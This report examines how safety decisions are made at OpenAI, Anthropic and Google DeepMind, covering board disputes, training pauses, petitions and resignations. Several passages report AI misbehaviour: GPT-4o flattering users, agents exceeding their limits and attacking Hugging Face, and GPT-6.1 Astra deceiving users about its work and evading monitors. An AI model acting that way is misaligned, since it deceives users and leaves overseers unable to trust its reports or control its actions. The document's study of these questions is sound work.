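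*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, on topics from accessibility to safety. It found that work on responsible AI had become more professional and routine, but that many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations. The studies predate the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether those incidents gave safety staff more influence.

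### Burnout and departures

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review reported on burnout among ethics staff in her 2022 article *Responsible AI Has a Burnout Problem*. She described how Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had taken medical leave because of stress.

The most specific recent figures come from a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who runs a self-improvement website. He discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Of the 60 to 110 people who answered each question, 59% had some experience of burnout, 68% had trouble switching off after work, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical depressive or anxiety disorder.

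The respondents worked on several causes, including existential risk and animal welfare, so the figures do not specifically describe staff at AI developers. The survey also had no comparison group. Junior academics also work long hours and compete for few secure jobs, and they might give similar answers without believing their research endangers anyone.

Strain can come from too much work, too little authority or the belief that the technology is dangerous. An employer can ease the strain of overwork by hiring more testers or moving a deadline, and perhaps the strain of too little authority by giving staff more say. Neither would necessarily help someone who believes that the technology will kill people.

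Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI after a little over seven months, seems to have burned out mainly from overwork. In the announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *'I am burnt out'*, he blamed "intensive work" for his burnout and said he was proud of what he had helped to create. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), he had also written that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", so fear may have contributed. His own explanation doesn't support counting him simply as someone who left over safety.

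*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of AI professionals, shows a lack of authority more clearly. Participants said they felt exhausted and discouraged when others repeatedly dismissed their fairness concerns as impractical or treated them as a low priority. This resembles the moral distress that nurses report. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, described a related problem when he resigned in February 2026. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, he wrote that it was hard to ensure the organisation's principles truly guided its actions. Even his senior position may not have given him enough influence over what mattered to him. But he also wrote that "the world is in peril", and his letter does not make clear which problem weighed more in his decision to resign.

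A Financial Times report of September 2026, summarised in Korean in SBS News' *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, describes all three kinds of strain. Several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, were on sick leave because of stress, which sources blamed on tight testing schedules and worry about how fast AI was spreading and improving. A Google DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission, and that many people were leaving or taking sick leave. The employee mentioned a sense of losing control and of building something harmful.

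The causes can also reinforce each other. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of the same report, quotes a former AISI employee as saying that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. People who believe this may find it hard to refuse extra work or go home on time. In Greenberg's survey, 56% of respondents reported guilt. More authority could make matters worse for people with this belief, who would then feel responsible for every release they failed to stop.

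The material some testers work with is a further source of strain. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) examines red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, often by repeatedly playing a malicious user. Rotating the task or offering counselling might make that work less disturbing, whereas a right to delay the release would not.

The Financial Times also counted more than 12 senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the previous two years while voicing safety concerns. That is a large number for a small field, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many senior researchers left for other reasons or shared the concerns and stayed.

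### Who answers and what they are free to say

People choose whether to answer a survey or talk to a researcher, and that choice can distort the results in either direction. Suppose 30% of a developer's 1,000 employees fear retaliation. If 20% of the fearful employees answer a survey and 10% of the others do, fearful people will make up 46% of the respondents. If fear reduces the response rate among fearful employees to 5% and the others' rate stays at 10%, the figure will be 18%. A reader who sees only the published percentage cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

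Interviews with former employees are biased in another way. These people can speak more freely, but they may have left because they lost an argument, and they know little about what has changed since. Employees who raised a concern and got what they wanted have less reason to talk to journalists.

Confidentiality agreements restrict both groups. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses may limit public disclosure but leave employees free to report concerns internally or to a regulator. That freedom doesn't extend to interviews an academic plans to publish, so a cautious employee may still refuse to talk. Sayidali and colleagues recount that one researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and in 2025 it said it used non-disparagement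 clauses only in specific mutual agreements.

Staff may also censor themselves without any threat from a manager. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that everyone at a company may gain when it deploys a model or its market value rises, so an employee who reports a problem could cost colleagues money. Its suggested remedies include credibly anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what employees may legally disclose. These seem sensible, but anonymity is hard to protect in a team of four, where colleagues can often guess who mentioned a particular test.

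Most studies of responsible AI are also small. Deng and colleagues found that the 106 studies that used interviews had an average of 27 participants, and that only two of all 161 studies included a controlled experiment. Interviews with 27 people can reveal an unexpected problem, but they cannot show how common it is. Press reports with more sources have the same limitation. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees there reportedly no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most capable models, but "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them.

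None of this research compares companies that assign decision rights differently. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi judges from his conversations that Anthropic's technical staff understand safety better than people at other developers, though he thinks much of Anthropic does not share that culture. He may be right, but the companies also hire different people, so his impressions cannot isolate the effect of their rules on who decides. AIWI does not intend to compare companies and does not require respondents to name their employer.

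A larger survey would only partly solve this. To detect a difference between 30% of staff fearing retaliation at one developer and 45% at another, researchers would need about 160 randomly chosen respondents from each, and they still would not know why the companies differed. Comparing teams inside one company would be more informative. At OpenAI, for example, some teams can pause research after an alert, while most employees can only request a summary before a release. Researchers could ask both groups what they knew about a specific recent decision, whether they objected and what happened next, then repeat the questions after the company changed either group's rights.

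## Cases in which executives and boards decided

Interviews and surveys rarely identify the decision that worried an employee, but several decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic have become public in enough detail to compare who was entitled to make them with who made them. Most were made at OpenAI, so they are better evidence about that company than about the industry.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, November 2023

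A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its board had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders who depended on executives for most of what they knew about the company.

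Keach Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, reports that Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave these directors documents about Altman's conduct. According to one document, Altman had told Murati that the legal department saw no need for a joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board to review a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he had not told Altman that.

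On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave staff no examples. Hagey reports that they did not want to expose Murati as a source. Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. OpenAI announced Altman's return within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

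The staff also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. An employee could have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's silence or fear of losing money, and we cannot tell these motives apart from the letter. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* (2024) that staff had been led to believe the only alternative to Altman's return was the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Few of the signatories had seen the board's evidence, and they knew that their colleagues were signing. Their decisions were therefore not fully independent, which makes the near-unanimity weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

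People involved still dispute how much safety had to do with the dismissal. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review in March 2024, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. The two accounts may be compatible, because the board's distrust could have extended to what it was told about safety.

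The episode shows that formal authority can have little effect when other people can make a decision unworkable. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority tends to lie with whoever has the information. OpenAI's staff knew less than the board about the reasons for the dismissal, but they prevailed because the company was worth little without them and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Their joint threat to leave was as effective as a veto, although they had no vote. They used it to restore an executive whom the board did not trust, so strong staff influence does not necessarily strengthen a body responsible for safety. The outcome also does not show that the board was right.

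### Later changes to OpenAI's board

A month later, in December 2023, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* reported that Altman and his team would decide on releases but that OpenAI's new board could reverse their decisions. Blocking a release is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive and gives staff much less reason to revolt, so directors may be more willing to do it.

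The first arrangement for using this power was weak because Altman helped advise the board on decisions he could make himself. OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). In September, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Altman left the committee. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* stated that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released that month. It is not known whether the review changed anything.

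In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation. According to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, the company promised to put safety and security before financial considerations when making safety and security decisions. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board, but only as an observer. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers his safety committee already had, such as requesting that a release be delayed until certain safeguards are in place. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, thought the commitments might matter a great deal or have no practical effect, and that nobody could yet tell which.

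### The GPT-4 test in India

The joint safety board mentioned in the documents about Altman was supposed to approve new uses of OpenAI's models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Kevin Roose, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Kokotajlo also said he had heard that the safety board had not approved the test.

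Microsoft's engineers knew what the test contained, and at least some people at OpenAI found out. Hagey reports that neither Altman nor Brockman brought up the test during a six-hour board meeting, and that an employee mentioned it to one of OpenAI's outside directors in a corridor afterward. Nobody has publicly identified the person at Microsoft who decided to start the test. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release once it learned of the test.

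Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It remains unclear how much Altman knew at the time of the meeting.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, Microsoft carried out a decision that the joint safety board had not ratified. The safety board could refuse approval only if Microsoft asked for it, and it apparently had no reliable way to notice a release that bypassed it. OpenAI's own directors had no better way to notice until an employee chose to speak up.

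### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's leadership had formal authority over changes to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, describes what the decision-makers knew about one update. The update looked good in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had tested specifically for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

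OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT praised bad ideas. The company later said of its decision to release the model despite the testers' concerns, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," according to NBC Los Angeles.

OpenAI does not dispute the warning, but it has not named the person who overrode it. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published ten days before the release, covers severe harms such as mass deaths, and nothing suggests that it required OpenAI to send an update to the Safety Advisory Group because of its tone. The decision may therefore have complied with the framework.

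Like the engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers were worried but lacked the figures to prove their case. Their unease was also much vaguer than the engineers', and a company that stopped every update that felt slightly off would release very little. Given what OpenAI knew, its decision to go ahead was less reckless than it looks in hindsight, but it would probably have done better to hold the update for a few days and ask the testers what had bothered them. OpenAI later promised to give such impressions more weight and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

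### The delayed open-weight model

Three months later, Altman postponed a release himself. OpenAI had planned to publish the weights of a new model the following week, and it could not have withdrawn them afterwards. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025), he announced on 12 July that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It was the second delay that summer.

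OpenAI published the weights in August. Its testers had first retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to imitate what an attacker might do with a copy. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. The SAG's role is clearer here than in any other public case, and what OpenAI has disclosed fits its framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready in July, or whether Altman acted on the SAG's advice.

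### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, executives at Anthropic proposed a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy that made the company's pledge to pause depend mainly on having a significant lead over competitors. The board had the authority to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The executives who proposed the change had the most detailed knowledge of the company's models and of how close its competitors were.

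The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises the company's argument that the world ends up less safe if one developer stops while its competitors race ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told Time in *Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that a unilateral commitment made little sense when competitors were advancing so fast.

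The argument assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI development safer, for instance because its research or conduct influences other developers, and that Anthropic would lose that influence if it paused. A pause of a few weeks might reduce its influence very little, while one of several years might leave it irrelevant. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one.

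Critics can reply that a developer most needs a firm rule when it faces competition. If several developers each promise to pause only when they are well ahead, none of them will pause in a close race, even if they all think the models are dangerous. A promise to pause if the others do would work better, although each company would need a way to check on the others. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft of the policy, told Time he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

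Later events support both sides. OpenAI paused some of its training in August without waiting for its competitors, which shows that a developer in a close race can stop, at least briefly. The Next Web doubted that such restraint would last under commercial pressure. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, which fits Anthropic's view that restraint works best when developers share it.

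The decision appears to have followed the procedure for changing the policy, but it is not publicly known whether any director, trustee or senior researcher objected.

### OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents in which its models went beyond the limits set for them. The first also followed new test results for Astra, and leadership had formal authority over the response.

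The staff and outside experts who assessed Astra had the crucial information. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and was safe enough to release.

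In its announcements, OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we" and names no person or committee. Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that this was the first time it had paused any development over safety. But OpenAI continued Astra training and tests that met the new controls. Whether this partial pause satisfied the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards. The company has not published what the SAG advised or whether the SSC reviewed the decision.

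OpenAI gave slightly different explanations for the pause. Its announcement on 18 August linked the slowdown to the July incident and the evidence about Astra, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. According to Constantin, Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the July incident because it had underestimated what the model could do. The people with the authority to stop that work lacked the information they needed, so a stronger veto would not have helped.

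The September case tested the new rules, which authorized on-call teams to pause the run and relied on the monitoring system to inform them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI stopped the run on 20 September about two and a half hours after the alert, though the limit was 30 minutes. The delay does not prove that the teams broke the rule, since it applies to likely breaches of critical security boundaries and they may have judged this incident less serious at first.

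OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models until it had added further precautions. The halt covered far more than the single run that caused the alert, so someone more senior than the teams on call probably made the decision. OpenAI's account links the halt to the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer.

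### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Leadership again had formal authority, and the company's safety staff had the test results. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

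The Wall Street Journal described the tests more harshly, reporting that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. News organisations also differ on whether OpenAI scrapped the model or only held it back.

Jain's public explanation suggests that leadership and the safety staff agreed, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision or whether the SAG recommended it. It is also unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to hold back the model or OpenAI went further than its own rules required. Jain also said that OpenAI wants models to be safe inside the company but sets an extremely high bar for releasing them to users. Shelving a release therefore doesn't necessarily stop internal deployment, where a model that exceeds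 its authorisation could also do damage.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but objects that a private company should not be making such a decision. The same executives could have chosen to release Astra 6.1, and outsiders would have had no formal way to stop them beforehand. A regulator with a veto would remove this dependence on the company's goodwill, but it would need access to the test results and the expertise to interpret them.

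### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic's leadership presumably had the authority to pause the company's training, and its staff had the evidence on which reinforcement learning environments were risky. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations and paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

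Both statements can be true, because a company can suspend its riskiest training while the rest continues at full speed. It is not publicly known who ordered the pause, whether staff had asked for it earlier, or whether Anthropic's policy required it.

### When leadership stopped and when it went ahead

The table compares the decisions by what is publicly known about who made them.

| Decision | Who had formal authority | Who is known to have decided | Whether the company followed its procedure |
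|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Altman, 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Four of the six directors | A law firm found that the board acted within its discretion |
| Test GPT-4 in India, 2022 | The joint safety board | Unnamed people at Microsoft | No |
| Release the GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's leadership | Unknown | Unknown; the framework did not cover sycophancy |
| Delay the open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI's leadership | Altman announced it | Apparently |
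| Drop the pledge to pause, 2026 | Anthropic's board | Executives and the board | Apparently |
| Pause training in August 2026 | OpenAI's leadership | Unknown | Partly unclear |
| Stop one run and then wider work in September 2026 | Teams on call for the run; leadership for the rest | Unknown | The run stopped later than the 30-minute rule suggests |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's leadership | Unknown | Unknown |
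| Pause riskier training environments, 2026 | Probably Anthropic's leadership | Unknown | Unknown |

The GPT-4o update is the only case in which leadership clearly heard a warning and overrode it. In the Indian case, Microsoft bypassed the reviewers before they could give a warning, although Kokotajlo's account suggests that the safety board later let the release continue despite reports of strange behaviour. Leadership stopped or delayed work in five cases: the open-weight model, the two sets of pauses at OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's training environments.

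The kind of evidence may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had test results that pointed to danger for Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, and an alert about an actual event before the September pause. For GPT-4o, the test results supported release and only the testers' impressions went against it. If executives generally trust measurements more than impressions, the choice of tests matters as much as who approves the release. A developer that wants testers to have real authority should let them turn a vague worry into a new test before the decision.

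OpenAI's circumstances had also changed by August 2026. It faced much more public scrutiny than in April 2025, and Axios notes that both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Another serious incident could have hurt the share sale as well as outsiders. Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. The stops of 2026 are encouraging, but they are therefore weak evidence of what leadership would do if a warning threatened a product the company badly needed.

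OpenAI's board is not publicly known to have blocked a release that leadership had approved in any of these cases. The power it gained after November 2023 may have influenced executives without being used, since people sometimes drop weak proposals that they expect to be vetoed. It may equally have made no difference.

### Why public cases cannot give a rate

Counting five stops and one or two overrides cannot show how often leadership follows warnings from safety staff, because the public learns of some decisions much more often than of others.

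A company has more reason to announce a pause that makes it look responsible than to disclose that a safety team persuaded a product team to drop a feature, or that executives refused a release before outsiders had heard of the model. When leadership overrides a safety warning, the public usually finds out only if something goes wrong or a former employee talks. Outsiders also hear little about the many releases that staff approved without objection.

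The public record can be misleading about how often companies override warnings. For example, two hypothetical companies each receive 100 warnings. The first stops work 80 times and overrides the other 20 warnings. It announces eight of the stops, and four of the overrides become public. The second stops work 40 times and overrides 60 warnings, but it also announces eight stops, and four of its overrides become public. Outsiders see the same record at both companies, although the second overrides warnings three times as often.

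People who could correct the record are often not allowed to speak. O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. A yearly count of the releases it delayed would reveal very little about its discussions, which there may be good reasons to keep private. To turn that count into a rate, the SAG would also have to count every recommendation against a release, including those that leadership rejected without any harm becoming public.

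## Cases in which staff tried to influence safety decisions

Staff at AI developers have no vote on releases, so they have mostly tried to influence safety decisions through petitions, resignations and pressure on executives. The letter that helped restore Altman in November 2023 worked because nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave together. Later campaigns about safety had fewer supporters. Their effects are also harder to trace, because executives were responding to security incidents, test results and politicians at the same time.

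### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024, Vox reported on non-disparagement agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' equity at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign one. Within days, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements. CEO Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained similar terms.

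Former employees seem to have caused this change by describing the agreements and giving documents to journalists. They had no formal right to change the agreements, and they could not threaten to resign because they had already left. Their influence came from what they knew and from Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his money.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked developers not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

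That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which met part of the letter's request about reporting. The letter may have contributed only a little, because US senators had also questioned the company in the meantime. No leading developer appears to have accepted the most demanding request, which was about confidential information.

### A petition that executives also signed

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Business Today reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who coined this use of "pacing", said 1,386 people had signed. Of these, 394 worked at OpenAI. In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*,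 Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the frontier developers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, as did Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to Axios, all the frontier companies backed the petition. Their support made it safer for employees to sign, but it also makes the number of signatures weaker evidence of dissent. Executives risked little by endorsing the petition, because it asked the government to act and did not require any company to stop a training run.

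OpenAI paused some of its training the following month, but it attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and its new evidence about Astra. The petition may have made that decision easier to defend to staff and investors. Its clearest effect was that executives adopted Wang's term when they talked about slowing down. The signatories had no formal right to an answer, and they did not threaten to leave if the companies ignored them.

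### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the staff coalition

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Several researchers then spoke publicly while keeping their jobs. The Irish Times reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down.

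Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He had also told employees at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, according to two people who were there.

The promise about evaluators was the most definite decision to follow the resignation. Coxon probably hastened it, but Amodei had already signed the petition in July. Some staff wanted executives to go further, but two people told The New York Times (in an article reprinted by The Irish Times) that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause.

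Coxon gave up any further say inside Anthropic to get the publicity that gave him influence. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The possibility that people will leave can make managers listen, but those who care most about a decline in quality may leave first, which weakens the protest of those who stay.

*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, in May 2024. John Schulman, who led the company's alignment work, moved to Anthropic that August, and its safety lead, Lilian Weng, left in November. Their departures may have strengthened safety work elsewhere, but they may also have left fewer senior people at OpenAI to object to a release.

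In February 2026, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). She explained her reasons in a newspaper essay, but there is no public sign that OpenAI changed its advertising plans in response.

Two days after Coxon left, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to give people an alternative to resigning. It aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin urged people who kept their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". A coalition could make it harder for a company to punish an individual objector. The group has not published its membership numbers, and no decision is known to have changed because of it.

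### Researchers whom companies cannot easily replace

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence over their employers. Companies had offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

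The best-documented example concerns OpenAI's links to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had donated $25 million to the group, and he had planned to give another $25 million. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, about the links at a tense meeting in May 2026. On 1 June, OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group's activities.

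Some employees welcomed the statement, but Transformer found that it did not mention that Lehane had advised on creating the group. Staff had enough influence to get a public answer but could not check whether the answer was complete.

At the end of September, Brockman told staff he had no plans to make the second donation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits employees with the change and draws on internal Slack messages. Emarat Al Youm, an Emirati newspaper that summarised Lovely's report, adds that staff warned of people leaving for Anthropic. Brockman called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

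Staff pressure was probably the main cause. Employees had no formal right over the decision because it was about Brockman's own money, and the warning about Anthropic shows that scarcity mattered. But the decision affected lobbying, not which models OpenAI trained or released, and a company can drop a donation much more easily than a product.

Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI replied that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. Curi's sources close to the companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three accounts could be partly right.

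If staff did help win support for the audit bill, they used informal influence to seek formal rights for outsiders, and those rights would not depend on anyone's market value. OpenAI's support continued after its dispute with three safety researchers in October. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company backed annual independent audits and effective shutdown controls in a letter to California's governor that month.

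Some people in Washington disliked the researchers' influence. One source close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and officials complained that companies alternated between supporting and opposing proposals. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. A company whose staff can overturn an agreement is a less reliable partner, including for a government that wants to agree on safety rules.

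### Union activity at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind have tried to gain influence through a union. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google selling AI services to the Israeli military and dropping a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. About 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, but Google is not known to have ended a contract because of it.

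A recognised union would have a more durable position than a few star researchers, because its rights do not depend on how hard each member is to replace. But when a British employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the legal procedure can require it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not over the decisions that worry staff, such as which customers it serves or which models it releases. Staff would need an agreement with Google to get a say in those decisions, and might have to threaten to strike to win one.

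### Warnings about monitoring and unreleased models

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress, who cited The New York Times.

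Pachocki had said that monitoring was lacking because OpenAI underestimated what the model could do. If the employees' account is correct, executives had also heard a warning and prioritized the schedule. The two employees had the relevant information but no authority to stop the tests. This is one of the few known cases in which such authority might have prevented an incident, although the public does not know how specific their warning was.

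By late November, the disagreement had spread to whether some models should be released at all. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report, which drew on more than two dozen sources, many employees had doubts, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to go on training new ones. Their two main technical worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its rewards by evading safeguards, and that the most advanced models sometimes gave deceptive explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them.

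Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and Inc. Russia reported that some of Axios's sources thought company leaders underestimated the danger. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

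Anthropic's point is a good objection to employees who would accept unlimited internal use, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a research environment. It does not answer those who want training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. The delay changed a safety decision, but neither Anthropic nor its staff have said publicly that employees caused it.

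### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. Korbak had also been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

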